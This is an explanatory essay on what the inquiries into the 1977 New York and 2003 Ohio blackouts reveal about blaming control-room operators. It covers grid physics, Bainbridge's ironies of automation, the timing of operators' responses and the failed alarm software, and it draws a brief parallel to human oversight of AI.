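# What grid blackout investigations show about blaming the people who oversee automated systems

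## How grid control rooms work and what inquiries mean by operator error

A power grid is a network of power plants, high-voltage lines and substations that delivers electricity to customers. Operators work in shifts around the clock in control rooms, where they monitor the grid and give or carry out switching orders. After a large blackout, governments or regulators usually appoint an inquiry, and inquiries have often found that operators acted wrongly or too late. The same inquiries often also found that alarms had failed, that the screens did not show the problem, or that nobody had settled who could act. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) compared that blackout with earlier North American ones. It listed several recurring factors, including inadequate training, poor communication and operators who could not visualise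 events on the whole system.

How much blame such operators deserve also matters outside the electricity industry. Companies and lawmakers now assign people to watch AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. Blackout inquiries document, sometimes minute by minute, how well a similar arrangement has worked on the grid.

### Balance, line flows and voltage

Power plants have to generate electricity at the moment someone uses it. Batteries have eased this constraint in recent years, but they too have to discharge at the moment of demand. On an alternating-current grid, frequency indicates whether supply matches demand. It is nominally 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow slightly and the frequency drops; when generation exceeds demand, it rises. Small changes are normal, but large ones cause vibrations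 that can damage turbine blades, so power plants have protective equipment that disconnects them. Every plant that disconnects during a shortage makes it worse.

Power divides among all the connected paths in a grid, with more flowing where there is less opposition, so operators mostly cannot send it down a chosen line. If one line drops out, its share moves to the others immediately. The extra current heats those lines, which makes the metal expand and the lines sag. A line that sags too close to a tree short-circuits.

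For example, suppose an operator oversees three identical lines running side by side, each carrying 300 megawatts and able to carry 400 in an emergency. Everything looks normal, but if one line fails, the other two must carry 450 megawatts each, which is over their limit.

To prevent this, the N-1 rule requires operators to run the grid so that the loss of any single element, such as a line or a power plant, causes no further failures. Under the rule, the three lines may carry a total of 800 megawatts, not 900. After a loss, the rule applies again to the remaining elements, so with two lines left, the safe total drops to 400 megawatts. In 2003, North American policy gave operators at most 30 minutes to make that kind of adjustment. A grid can therefore breach the N-1 rule while every line is within its limit and every customer has power. Detecting the breach requires calculating what would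 happen if an element failed.

Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure that drives current, needs its own balancing. It depends heavily on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but raises or lowers voltage. Motors, transformers and air conditioners need reactive power to maintain their magnetic fields, and heavily loaded lines consume it too. It travels poorly over long distances when the grid is busy, so it has to come from nearby generators or from capacitors, devices that inject it locally. If the supply runs short, voltage falls and can collapse. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which pushes voltage up. Excessive voltage can break through insulation and cause dangerous arcs.

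### How a cascade spreads

Protective relays guard lines and generators from damage. The most common type on transmission lines divides the measured voltage by the measured current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the result is low, and the relay opens a circuit breaker to isolate the line.

In a severe disturbance, a line with no fault can give its relay the same reading as a faulted one, because it is carrying far too much current while the voltage around it has dropped. The relay then disconnects the line. Its power shifts to neighbouring lines, whose relays disconnect them too, while generators disconnect to protect themselves. The grid may break into electrical islands, each with too much or too little generation. Some islands regain a balance between supply and demand, and others black out.

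According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, human intervention cannot stop a cascade once it has started. In 2003, the fast phase lasted about seven minutes from the line failure that triggered it. People can influence the period beforehand, when lines are going out of service some minutes apart or the grid has fallen out of N-1 compliance without any outward sign. How long that period lasts, and how much of it an operator could have recognised at the time, varies widely between blackouts.

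### What operators see and what they can do

Operators see the grid through an energy management system, the software that collects measurements, displays them, raises alarms and sends commands. Equipment at substations and power plants reports line flows, voltages and switch positions at intervals of a few seconds to several minutes. No one can follow thousands of values by eye, so the software sounds an alarm when a device changes state or a measurement crosses a limit. Operators come to assume that nothing is wrong when they hear no alarms, which is reasonable while the alarm software is running but dangerous if it can stop without warning them.

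Two further programs analyze the grid's condition. A state estimator combines the incomplete measurements with a mathematical model of the network to estimate the present condition of the whole grid. Contingency analysis uses that estimate to calculate what would happen if a particular line or power plant were lost next, which can reveal the hidden overload in the three-line example. But a single line wrongly marked as in service can keep the state estimator from reaching a solution, leaving contingency analysis without a reliable estimate to use. In 2004 the Task Force noted that not all North American grid companies used state estimators, and that many did not run contingency analysis in real time.

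A grid company's operators normally watch their own territory. In North America, a reliability coordinator monitors a wide area and can direct the grid companies within it. Control rooms do much of their coordination by telephone, especially when data links fail or two sets of readings disagree.

The work of keeping the grid intact falls partly to devices and partly to people:

| Action | Who or what carries it out | Typical speed |
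|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a threatened line or generator | Protective relays | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Adjusting reactive power at a power plant | Automatic regulators on most generators; operators can ask for more | Continuous; minutes for a request |
| Cutting off customers when frequency falls | Automatic load shedding | Seconds |
| Cutting off customers when local voltage falls | Automatic load shedding, where a company has installed it | Several seconds |
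| Changing power plants' output to relieve a line | Mainly operators | Minutes |
| Cutting off customers before a collapse begins | Operators | Minutes |

Load shedding means deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. By 2003, automatic load shedding based on frequency was compulsory in North America. It generally began at 59.3 hertz and could drop at least 25 to 30 percent of demand in steps. Automatic load shedding based on voltage was optional. Where a company had chosen not to install it, the same protection depended on a person deciding, within minutes, to black out a city district before any wider failure had happened.

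The Task Force reviewed earlier disturbances and found that operators tended to cut back scheduled power sales but were reluctant to call for more generation, and more reluctant still to shed load, even when the whole system was at risk. This is a criticism of operators' conduct, but their reluctance is understandable. Shedding load does certain and immediate harm, and if it prevents a blackout, operators can't prove that the blackout would have happened.

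### Bainbridge's argument about automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explained why people in this position so often struggle. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from aircraft, but she opened with a passage in which other researchers named electric power networks as highly automated systems that still need people.

She argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and operators often get little support for them. Broadly, operators must monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

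Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. Knowledge is also harder to recall the less often a person uses it, and classroom teaching does not stick without practice. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has only been monitoring has no such feel and must act on minimal information. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

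People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, and Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system was not working. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. And if engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions in real time, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task."

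Bainbridge still saw a role for people in the control room. She recommended alarms on alarms, regular periods of manual control and simulator practice. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would so rarely have to intervene. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she said a reliable automatic response was necessary. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

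The argument applies to grids with some adjustment. Grid operators switch equipment, call power plants and manage flows every day, so much of their skill stays in use. They lack practice in emergencies, above all in shedding load on a large scale. Bainbridge's paper is a short synthesis of other people's studies and does not estimate how often these problems cause accidents. It gives reasons to look closely at an operator's circumstances, but it cannot show whether a particular operator performed well. A later paper, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), goes further in defending people, arguing that variability in human performance, which the discipline of human factors tends to treat as a liability, is an asset without which few of the discipline's own remedies would work.

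### What happened, what would have prevented it, and who is at fault

"Operator error" can mean that an operator broke a rule, that a different action would have averted the blackout, or that the operator deserves blame. Inquiries do not always distinguish these meanings, so it helps to ask separately what happened, what would have prevented it, and who is at fault.

Records and simulations can go a long way towards establishing what happened in a blackout. To find out what would have prevented it, investigators change one factor and work out the result. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force did this for the 2003 blackout and concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time, either manually or automatically, could have averted it. The finding therefore applies as much to whoever decided against an automatic scheme as to the operators on shift. Other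 changes, such as trimming the trees under the lines, might also have prevented the blackout. The calculation does not rank these possibilities by fault, and the operators stand out mainly because they had the last chance to act.

A person is at fault only if they also had a duty to act, some way of knowing that action was necessary, the authority and equipment to carry it out, and enough time. The Task Force partly recognised this. It linked the word "cause" to the organisations responsible for anticipating and preparing for trouble, and put failures to act that resulted from earlier conditions in a separate category. It wrote that the Ohio grid company had not responded to the loss of its lines because it lacked the information or insight to see the need. Even so, the same report lists as rule violations both the operators' failure to restore the grid to a safe state and the company's failure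 to give them adequate monitoring equipment.

Operators can still be at fault. Missing information excuses an operator who had no way to get it, but it is a much weaker excuse for one who ignored a string of warning calls. Hindsight bias, however, makes operators easier to blame because a past danger looks more obvious than it was. Operators can also become what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone, meaning that they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

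### Available time and needed time

Time is the easiest of the conditions for fault to measure. The available time runs from the first sign an operator could have noticed until action would no longer help. The time needed is how long it takes to notice the problem, understand it, get authority to act, and act.

Suppose a line fails at 14:00 and an alarm sounds. If nobody cuts demand by 14:40, a cascade will begin. The operator needs 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 10 to understand the danger, 8 to get a supervisor's approval and 10 to disconnect customers. That adds up to 30 minutes, which leaves 10 to spare, so an operator who does nothing would have to justify not acting.

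In the second version of this example, the alarm software has stopped. The first sign of trouble is a telephone call from a neighbouring control room at 14:25, 15 minutes before the 14:40 deadline. The operator takes the call within a minute but needs another 15 to understand it, because the screens still show a healthy grid. Approval and disconnection take as long as before, so the operator needs 34 minutes in total, 19 more than are available. Cutting demand by 14:40 would have prevented the blackout in both versions, but the operator could have done it only with a working alarm.

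Nuclear safety analysts have made this kind of comparison for years. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a timeline that starts with the total time before an undesired outcome and subtracts the delay before the first cue, the time to diagnose and the time to act, leaving the margin. In a study of a pressurised-water reactor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that analysts worked out the latest moment at which an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria, then compared that with the time the action takes. For manual actions during fires, NRC guidance calls for timed demonstrations in which people actually carry out the steps as far as possible. These tests show in advance whether a plan that relies on a person is realistic.

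Time also puts a ceiling on what skill can achieve. In a method that the NRC uses to estimate human error, the overall probability of failure is

P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

where P_c is the chance that people fail even with adequate time, by missing a sign, misunderstanding it, deciding badly, acting wrongly or coordinating poorly with another team. P_t is the chance that the action takes longer than the time available. Take an invented case in which P_c is 5 percent and P_t is 50 percent. The overall chance of failure is 52.5 percent. Replace the operator with one who never makes a mistake, and it falls only to 50.

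The measure's weak point is the choice of the first sign. In the example without alarms, suppose that a chart on the control-room wall had stopped moving at 14:05 and nobody mentioned it. If a competent operator should have noticed the frozen chart, the available time becomes 35 minutes, just enough for the 34 minutes needed. The same comparison is made for each blackout from 1977 to 2025, as far as the inquiry's timeline permits, and the parties often dispute the starting point.

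## New York 1977 and the system operator who was blamed

On the evening of 13 July 1977, Consolidated Edison (Con Edison), the grid company for New York City and most of Westchester County, lost its entire system. More than 8 million people had no electricity for 5 to 25 hours, and looters caused heavy losses. The company's system operator had the means to shed load, which meant cutting power to some customers to protect the rest of the system, and a dispatcher near Albany had been urging him to do so for about half an hour. The case therefore challenges the view that inquiries blame operators for the failures of equipment and management.

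The most detailed account is *The Con Edison Power Failure of July 13 and 14, 1977* (1978), by the staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). It gives the times of the main events to the second and includes transcripts of the telephone calls.

### The hour before the blackout

Just before the storm hit its lines, Con Edison was supplying about 6,100 megawatts, 2,200 of them imported. The New York Power Pool, an association of the state's grid companies, coordinated their operations from a control centre near Albany. Its senior dispatcher told a colleague later that evening, "I don't have any buttons to push here." He could monitor Con Edison's lines but could not disconnect the company's customers.

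At 20:37 lightning struck two lines in Westchester. Power should have returned to at least one of them within two seconds, but a loose locking nut and a badly designed protective circuit made the damage worse. A nuclear plant was cut off from customers and shut down, and a line from the west disconnected. Con Edison had lost 1,310 megawatts. Imports over its other lines rose to replace them, and the system stayed stable.

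The operator waited eight minutes before calling for more generation in the city. He nominally had 738 megawatts available within ten minutes, but most of the plants responded more slowly than he expected, and maintenance crews were inspecting several gas turbines that nobody had reported as unavailable. He also tried to phone his superior, the chief system operator, but got a wrong number and then a busy tone.

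Lightning struck two more lines at 20:56. One stayed out, which cut the last connection to the west, where 1,044 megawatts had been flowing. A relay with a bent contact then wrongly disconnected one of the two main lines from the north. The other was now carrying 1,356 megawatts against a short-term emergency limit of 1,016, and a line from New Jersey was carrying 907 against a limit of 717. Con Edison's procedures gave operators five minutes to reduce an overload of this kind.

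About a minute later the pool dispatcher told the operator, "you better shed some load." The operator replied that he was trying. At 20:59 the dispatcher asked him to shed about 400 megawatts and warned that otherwise "you're going to lose everything down there." He told the operator to press the button and worry about it afterwards. The dispatcher asked again at 21:02. The operator wanted the pool to relieve the northern line, and at about 21:05 he proposed disconnecting it. The dispatcher told him that this would put him in real trouble and asked once more why he couldn't shed load.

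Part of the problem was that the two men understood the state of the grid differently. According to FERC, the operator apparently thought the western line was connected but carrying no power. The dispatcher knew it was open and assumed the operator knew too. The dispatcher had also wrongly said that the operator's link to Long Island was lost, when the flow on it had only dropped to zero. The operator spent part of the next few minutes asking colleagues about equipment in Queens.

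By about 21:08 the operator was speaking to the chief system operator, who was at home. The chief took less than a minute to recognise from the operator's description that the western line was out. He told the operator to leave the northern line connected and reduce voltage, which would lower demand by about 150 megawatts against a shortfall of about 1,200. The operator began reducing voltage only after a second instruction some four minutes later. The two men stayed on the telephone, and for roughly 15 minutes neither the pool nor the Long Island grid company could get through to the operator, though the pool had a hot line that nobody used.

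At 21:19 the line that fed the northern route failed, probably because it sagged into a tree after more than 23 minutes of overload. The chief ordered the operator to try reconnecting lines and then, at about 21:20, to shed load. Meanwhile the pool dispatcher was telling another Con Edison employee to shed at least 600 megawatts immediately, and he soon raised that to 1,000. At 21:22 the Long Island company cut its link to protect its own system.

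The operator did not try to disconnect customers until about 21:24. "It won't trip the breakers," he told the chief. FERC's staff inferred that he had turned a master switch the wrong way, which disabled the buttons he was pressing. His attempt did not effectively reduce demand. At 21:29 equipment on the overloaded New Jersey line failed, and Con Edison was cut off from neighboring utilities with 28 percent less generation than it needed.

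Automatic load shedding then disconnected about 2,200 megawatts, and the frequency started to recover. But the city's underground cables now produced more reactive power than the system could absorb, so the voltage jumped. A protective relay then shut down a generator supplying 844 megawatts. The remaining plants weakened as the frequency fell again, and by 21:36 the whole system was down.

### Advice and orders

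FERC described the pool dispatcher's calls as "repeated advice or directives" without specifying which they were. Advice leaves the decision with the operator, whereas the person who gives an order makes the decision and has to answer for it. That difference could matter to an operator who is reluctant to shed load, especially if he fears the legal consequences. Reformers took up that fear after 2003.

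The dispatcher's early calls sounded like urgent advice, and he told a colleague that he had "asked" the operator to shed load. The first instruction that FERC's staff called an order came at 21:09 and concerned voltage. When the dispatcher finally phrased load shedding as a command, he was talking to someone else because he couldn't reach the operator. The pool had been running the state's power plants centrally only since April, and the staff of the Public Service Commission, New York's utility regulator, later recommended fixed terminology to make the pool's orders unambiguous.

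This ambiguity is a weak excuse for the operator, because he didn't need anyone's permission to shed the load. FERC's staff found that he was the only person both authorised and able to do it, and his company's five-minute rule already required him to deal with the overload. A clearer order would have put more pressure on him but given him no new power. When his own chief gave him a plain order at 21:20, he took almost four minutes to start carrying it out.

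The chief's earlier instruction is a better defence. From about 21:08 the chief, who was the operator's superior, was telling him to reduce voltage, a much weaker measure than the one the pool wanted. If the operator gave that instruction more weight than the pool's, the chief shares responsibility for the next 11 minutes. But Con Edison's procedures allowed, but did not require, operators to call a superior in an emergency. By calling, the operator in effect handed the decision to a man at home who had to learn the state of the grid by telephone.

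### Available and needed time

The time the operator had to shed load depends on which event counts as the first sign that he should have done so, and on which of two deadlines applies. After 21:19 he would have had to shed much more load, and after 21:29 the city was isolated.

| Possible first sign | Minutes until the northern supply failed (21:19) | Minutes until the city was isolated (21:29) |
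|---|---|---|
| Two lines exceed their emergency limits (20:56) | 23 | 34 |
| The pool first advises shedding load (20:57) | 22 | 33 |
| The chief identifies the open western line (21:08) | 11 | 22 |
| The chief orders load shedding (21:20) | None | About 10 |

The needed time is harder to estimate. The pool required each grid company to be able to shed half its load manually within 10 minutes. By FERC's figures, Con Edison's system operator could disconnect roughly a quarter of the company's load by remote control, or about 1,500 megawatts that evening, which was more than the whole shortfall. A rough estimate of the needed time is 15 minutes: 1 to notice the overload, 4 to understand it, none for approval and 10 to disconnect customers. Counting from the pool's first advice, that would have left him about 7 minutes to spare before the northern supply failed.

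The fair time to start the count is 20:56 or 20:57, and this doesn't rely on hindsight, since the pool dispatcher was warning of a collapse at the time. The system operator's defenders could argue for 21:08, when he learned that the western line was open, in which case he missed the first deadline but not the second. But he could already see that the remaining lines were overloaded, and he said so repeatedly on the telephone. He didn't need to know why, because shedding load in the city would have relieved them whichever other line was out.

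He lost only the last few minutes to the confusing master switch. If he had made the same mistake at 21:00, he would have had almost 20 minutes to find it before the northern supply failed.

### What the inquiries and the company said

The inquiries disagreed about how much the operator mattered. The *Staff report on July 13-14, 1977, electric system disturbance*, the preliminary federal report issued that August, concluded that the transmission network and its protective devices were inadequately designed. After a longer investigation, FERC put more weight on how people had run the system. It called the operator's failure to act the single most important cause of the blackout, but it also named a lack of alertness among management as the root cause and held management responsible for the system's failure to withstand the emergency.

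FERC also summarised the other inquiries. The city's inquiry called the control-room equipment "obsolescent" and held managers responsible for the operator's failure to act because they had not given him adequate directives, training and displays. Public Service Commission staff questioned his training and experience but also criticised the limited, poorly displayed information operators had to rely on. A consultant had found deficiencies in the control centre in 1975, but the centre was not due to be replaced until 1981. The state's investigation, known as the Clapp Report, listed operational error alongside poor planning, unavailable equipment, mechanical failure and a lack of unified command.

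The displays had a serious gap, because they didn't directly show which lines were in service and operators had to work it out from the power flows. FERC's staff nevertheless judged them adequate for an experienced operator and pointed out that the system operator could have checked the western line on a video display. The chief's quick diagnosis by telephone supports the staff's view, but the comparison is imperfect because the chief wasn't also taking calls from half a dozen other people.

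FERC found that Con Edison chose experienced people and taught them the emergency procedures in detail. But the company had no periodic tests or other way to check that they could still perform in an emergency. Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use applies here. When the operator was told to disconnect one group of customers, he asked the chief where he could do it, although the manual set out the procedure clearly. The controls made the task harder because the same master switch served two functions. FERC's staff recommended a single control for shedding large blocks of load, regular retraining, a simulator, and a second person to watch for trouble and take over in an emergency.

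Investigators also disagreed about the out-of-service equipment. A cable to New Jersey had been unavailable since September 1976 because a transformer had failed. The Clapp Report concluded that either this cable or the missing gas turbines would have prevented the blackout. FERC's staff thought the cable mattered less, since Con Edison knew it was out and had adjusted its operations, but they agreed that the wrong information about the turbines was significant.

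Con Edison's first public explanations focused on the weather and the equipment. The Philadelphia Daily News quoted a spokeswoman calling the blackout an "act of God" and the chairman, Charles Luce, saying that the automatic load-shedding mechanism had been inadequate. *Con Ed tells how it happened*, a summary of the company's interim report, said Con Edison would not assign blame until it had analysed all the data. Its final report, in December 1977, acknowledged that operators had been inadequately selected, trained and tested for emergencies, and that the load-shedding controls were needlessly complex. The Village Voice's *Blackout 1977* also described causes outside the control room, tracing the pressure on the New Jersey line to the broken cable and to generators that could not start fast enough.

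It is unclear what happened to the operator afterwards. FERC's list of corrective measures includes extra control-room staff, simpler controls and regular physical and psychological tests, but no disciplinary action against him. The transcripts show him asking for a "Mr. Durkin" when he tried to call his superior. Durkin, a former chief system operator, discusses the blackout in American Experience's *Charlie Durkin, Con Edison Operator*, an interview for a 2015 documentary.

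### Which failings remain his

Some of the charges against the operator don't hold up. FERC faults him for not making sure the reserve generation was available, yet its own account shows that nobody had told him about the turbines under inspection. He wasn't responsible for the protective circuits, the broken cable or the design of the master switch. He also deserves some credit for adjusting the New Jersey line, which was back within its normal limit before 21:19. The pool dispatcher and a dispatcher at a neighbouring company also tolerated the northern overload, and FERC's staff found it hard to understand why they did so for so long.

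The central failing is still his. For the 11 minutes before his superior worked out that the western line was open, he knew that the northern line was dangerously overloaded, had the authority and the controls to relieve it, and heard the right remedy several times. He tried other measures, one of which would have made things worse. Better displays would have corrected his picture of the grid, but he already had enough information to shed load. Stress and reluctance may explain why he didn't, and they reduce his blame but don't remove it.

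The operator still bears some of the blame, but events ten weeks later help show how large management's share was. On 26 September, lightning and related faults took out eight of Con Edison's lines and four large generators, a more severe loss than the one in July. This time the control room had already followed a new storm procedure, raising generation in the city and reducing the flow on its import lines. Staff cut voltage within 9 minutes of the first strike and manually disconnected 325 megawatts over the next 19 minutes. All customers had power again within 65 minutes of the first strike. FERC said this confirmed that the July collapse came mainly from poor operation and not from a lack of equipment. The comparison is imperfect because everyone involved remembered July and the company had been strengthening its control room. But it shows that Con Edison's staff could shed load by hand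 in a fast-moving storm once the company had prepared them, and the company had not ensured they were ready before July.

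## Ohio 2003 and the alarms that stopped without warning

The system operator in New York had known that his lines were carrying too much power, but on 14 August 2003 operators at FirstEnergy, a grid company in northern Ohio, spent most of the crucial hour unaware that they were losing lines. Their alarm software had stopped working without warning. The blackout that began on their grid shortly after 16:00 spread to eight US states and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, it cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, and some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The North American Electric Reliability Council's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) put the lost demand at more than 70,000 megawatts. The council, known as NERC, was the industry body that wrote the grid's operating standards, but it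 could not enforce them.

Four organisations were involved in the events in Ohio. FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, and American Electric Power (AEP) ran the one to its south. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, and PJM Interconnection (PJM) was AEP's.

### The hours before the first line failed

The day was hot but not extreme, and operators had handled higher demand earlier that summer. However, voltage around Cleveland was low. From 13:13 a FirstEnergy operator called several power plants to ask for more reactive power, complaining that voltages were "sagging all over the system." At 13:31 a 597-megawatt generator at Eastlake, one of the plants he had called, shut down while its staff tried to restore its reactive output. Cleveland and Akron then had to import more power over the remaining lines.

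FirstEnergy's operators did not run a contingency analysis after losing the generator, but they had not yet broken the N-1 rule. The Task Force later simulated more than 800 possible failures on the grid as it stood at 15:05 and found that it could have withstood any one of them.

MISO should have provided a second check, but its own tools were not working. At about 12:15 its state estimator stopped producing usable results because its model wrongly showed a disconnected line as in service. To fix the error, an analyst switched off the automatic cycle that ran the estimator every five minutes. He got a good result at 13:00, then went to lunch without switching the cycle back on.

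MISO discovered the oversight at about 14:40, but by then a tree had knocked out another line, in southern Ohio, and the model showed that one as working too. A MISO operator mistakenly confirmed that the line was in service, so an engineer spent the next 20 minutes looking for a solution that did not exist. MISO got its contingency analysis working again at 15:41 and returned it to automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

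### How the alarm software failed

The last valid alarm reached FirstEnergy's control room at 14:14. Investigators could tell that the alarm program had then stalled, but the manufacturer, GE Energy, took about eight weeks to find out why. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes the cause as a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of two processes acts first. A coding mistake let two processes write to the same block of data at once, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The error could occur only in a window of a few milliseconds, and GE's engineers reproduced it by slowing the system down. The Blaster computer worm, which had started spreading three days before the blackout, played no part.

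New events piled up behind the one that the program could not finish. Between 14:20 and 14:25, some terminals at FirstEnergy's substations stopped working. At 14:41 the main computer running the alarm program failed because of the stalled program, the data queuing for the terminals, or both. A backup computer took over automatically, but the alarm program was still stalled when it transferred, and the backup failed too at 14:54. With both computers down, the operators' screens sometimes took 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three.

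Each computer failure triggered an automatic page to FirstEnergy's IT staff. They restarted the main computer, and by 15:08 their diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, including the alarm program, which was still frozen. The IT staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. The Task Force found no sign that they had told the control room about the failures, either when they started work at 14:54 or when they finished. FirstEnergy said its IT staff did not know the alarms had failed, but the Task Force thought they would have known that losing both computers meant losing the alarms.

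To the operators, a stalled alarm program looked the same as a working one with no alarms to raise. The software might raise none for a while on a healthy grid, and it sent no regular signal to show that it was still working. The rest of the energy management system also seemed normal for much of the afternoon, because it kept collecting accurate measurements and sending them to MISO and AEP.

Some clues were visible. The paper charts on the control-room wall kept scrolling while both computers were down, but most of the pens drew flat lines. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported this, although its notes mention a recorded conversation at 15:01 about "flatlining." The alarm printer had also stopped. NERC observed that on a typical day the printer would have printed scores of routine alarms in the roughly 90 minutes before the operators suspected a fault.

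GE's Mike Unum told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug, and he doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a scientist at the research institute SRI International, replied that makers of critical systems were neglecting a large body of research on reliable software.

FirstEnergy could have protected itself without settling that argument. A second program could have sent a test event every minute and warned the operators if no alarm came out, whatever the cause of the fault. The company had no such check, even though its alarms had failed before. One employee told investigators that it was not unusual for them to "die completely," so the company had good reason to expect another failure, though not this particular one.

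### The lines and the telephone calls

At 15:05:41 the Harding-Chamberlin line, one of the high-voltage lines supplying Cleveland, short-circuited through a tree and disconnected. It was carrying only 44 percent of its permitted load, but trees under FirstEnergy's lines had grown tall enough to reach them even at loads like this. The other lines were still within normal limits, but the grid now breached the N-1 rule because, for example, losing the Hanna-Juniper line next would push another line past its emergency limit. FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to correct this, until about 15:35.

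The Hanna-Juniper line failed at 15:32:03, again because of a tree, while carrying 88 percent of its limit. Smaller lines around Akron began to sag and fail at 15:39, which cut off about 600 megawatts of customer demand. The Star-South Canton line failed at 15:41:35. The power these lines had carried shifted to the Sammis-Star line. That line disconnected at 16:05:57, when its relays registered the heavy flow and low voltage as a short circuit, and after that no operator could have stopped the cascade.

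Throughout this period people outside the control room were telling FirstEnergy's operators that something was wrong:

| Time | What callers reported | How FirstEnergy's operators responded |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP says the Star-South Canton line disconnected at 14:27 and then reconnected | They have seen nothing at their end |
| 15:19 | AEP says equipment at the substation confirms the event | They have no alarms, so they see no problem |
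| 15:35 | Power plants and another FirstEnergy control centre report electrical disturbances | They suspect a fault on local lines or someone else's grid |
| 15:36 | MISO warns of an overload linked to the Hanna-Juniper line | They look into it but do not declare an emergency |
| 15:42 and 15:46 | The Perry nuclear plant reports voltage swings and warns that it may shut down | They start sending staff to substations at 15:48 |
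| 15:45 | AEP reports more overloaded lines | They recognise that Star-South Canton is out |
| 15:56 | PJM says Sammis-Star is over its emergency limit | They cannot confirm it and suspect that AEP has lost major equipment |

AEP's first call was easy to misread because the line had reconnected by itself, so an operator who checked it on the screen at 14:32 would have found it in service. But he should have been concerned that AEP had a record of the event and FirstEnergy had none. FirstEnergy staff discussed this with some concern at 14:51 but did not pursue it. AEP's staff had doubts too, and a minute after their second call they decided to treat their own equipment's reading as a "fluke." Harding-Chamberlin had by then been out for a quarter of an hour.

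Some of the information from outside was wrong. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew near Hanna-Juniper reported a fault but named a different line. The operator could see power flowing on the line the crew named, which added to the confusion. FirstEnergy also used a higher emergency limit for Sammis-Star, 1,310 megavolt-amperes (the unit for total power, including reactive power), than the 1,076 used by MISO, PJM and AEP. FirstEnergy and the others could therefore have looked at the same flow and disagreed about whether it was an emergency.

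At 15:42 an operator told the IT staff that nothing seemed to be updating and that "we've got something seriously sick." This is the earliest firm evidence that anyone in the control room understood that the computer system was failing. One operator's log records the loss of alarms at 14:14. The entry would be damning if he wrote it then, but the Task Force could not tell when he wrote it, and NERC concluded that he had apparently added it later. NERC also found no recording, interview or log showing that anyone discussed the problem before 15:42.

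The operators and IT staff then considered restarting the whole energy management system. They decided against it because the grid was precarious and a full restart would have left them with even less information. At about 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. FirstEnergy did a full restart early the next morning, and it fixed the fault.

Telephone transcripts released by a committee of the US House of Representatives soon made the control room's confusion public. Smith (2003), in *Blaster / Power Outage Follow up*, a post on a computer-security mailing list, passed on a news story about them. In one call, a FirstEnergy operator told MISO, "We have no clue," and complained about the company's computer. The story did not give the exact time of the call, so it does not establish that he knew any earlier that the alarms had stopped.

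### How much time the operators had

The earlier finding that cutting 1,500 megawatts could have averted the blackout applies to any time before Sammis-Star failed at 16:05:57. Investigators also simulated cuts before Star-South Canton failed at 15:41. Cutting 500 megawatts would have lowered the flow on that line from 91 to 87 percent of its emergency limit, and cutting 1,000 would have lowered it to 81 percent. A tree had already made the line more likely to fail, so the team could not say whether either cut would have saved it, but the simulations indicated that cutting load at that stage would have kept Sammis-Star in service.

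The Task Force had been less optimistic in its interim report of November 2003. In the chapter *How and Why the Blackout Began*, it estimated that by about 15:46 operators would have had to cut at least 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts, and that even this might have been too late. By the final report's account, the operators therefore had up to 20 minutes longer to act. The final report's analysis is more detailed, but the earlier doubt is a reason not to treat the deadline as exact.

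Because the alarms had failed, how long the operators had to respond depends on which telephone call should have alerted them. If the alarms had worked, that time would have started with the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line.

| First sign | Minutes until Star-South Canton failed (15:41:35) | Minutes until Sammis-Star failed (16:05:57) |
|---|---|---|
| **With working alarms:** Harding-Chamberlin fails (15:05:41) | 36 | 60 |
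| **Without alarms:** AEP's first call (14:32) | 70 | 94 |
| **Without alarms:** AEP's second call (15:19) | 23 | 47 |
| **Without alarms:** MISO's call (15:36) | 6 | 30 |
| **Without alarms:** an operator reports the computer fault (15:42) | None | 24 |

The call at 14:32 came half an hour before there was any emergency to deal with, so counting from it only seems to give the operators more time. At most, the call could have led them to discover the alarm failure. If it had, they would have been ready for the first line loss and had the same 60 minutes as operators with working alarms.

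It is uncertain how much time the operators needed. Two minutes seems enough to notice an alarm, and ten to run a contingency analysis. A FirstEnergy vice president, Steve Morgan, initially doubted that operators could have run the analysis in the nine minutes between the second and third line failures, though he agreed that they had the tools. Using the two-minute and ten-minute estimates, operators with working alarms would have had 48 minutes left to cut load before Sammis-Star failed. If they had started the analysis at 15:42, they would have had 14 minutes left. If AEP's second call had prompted them to act, and they had taken another ten minutes to establish that the alarms were dead, they would have had 27.

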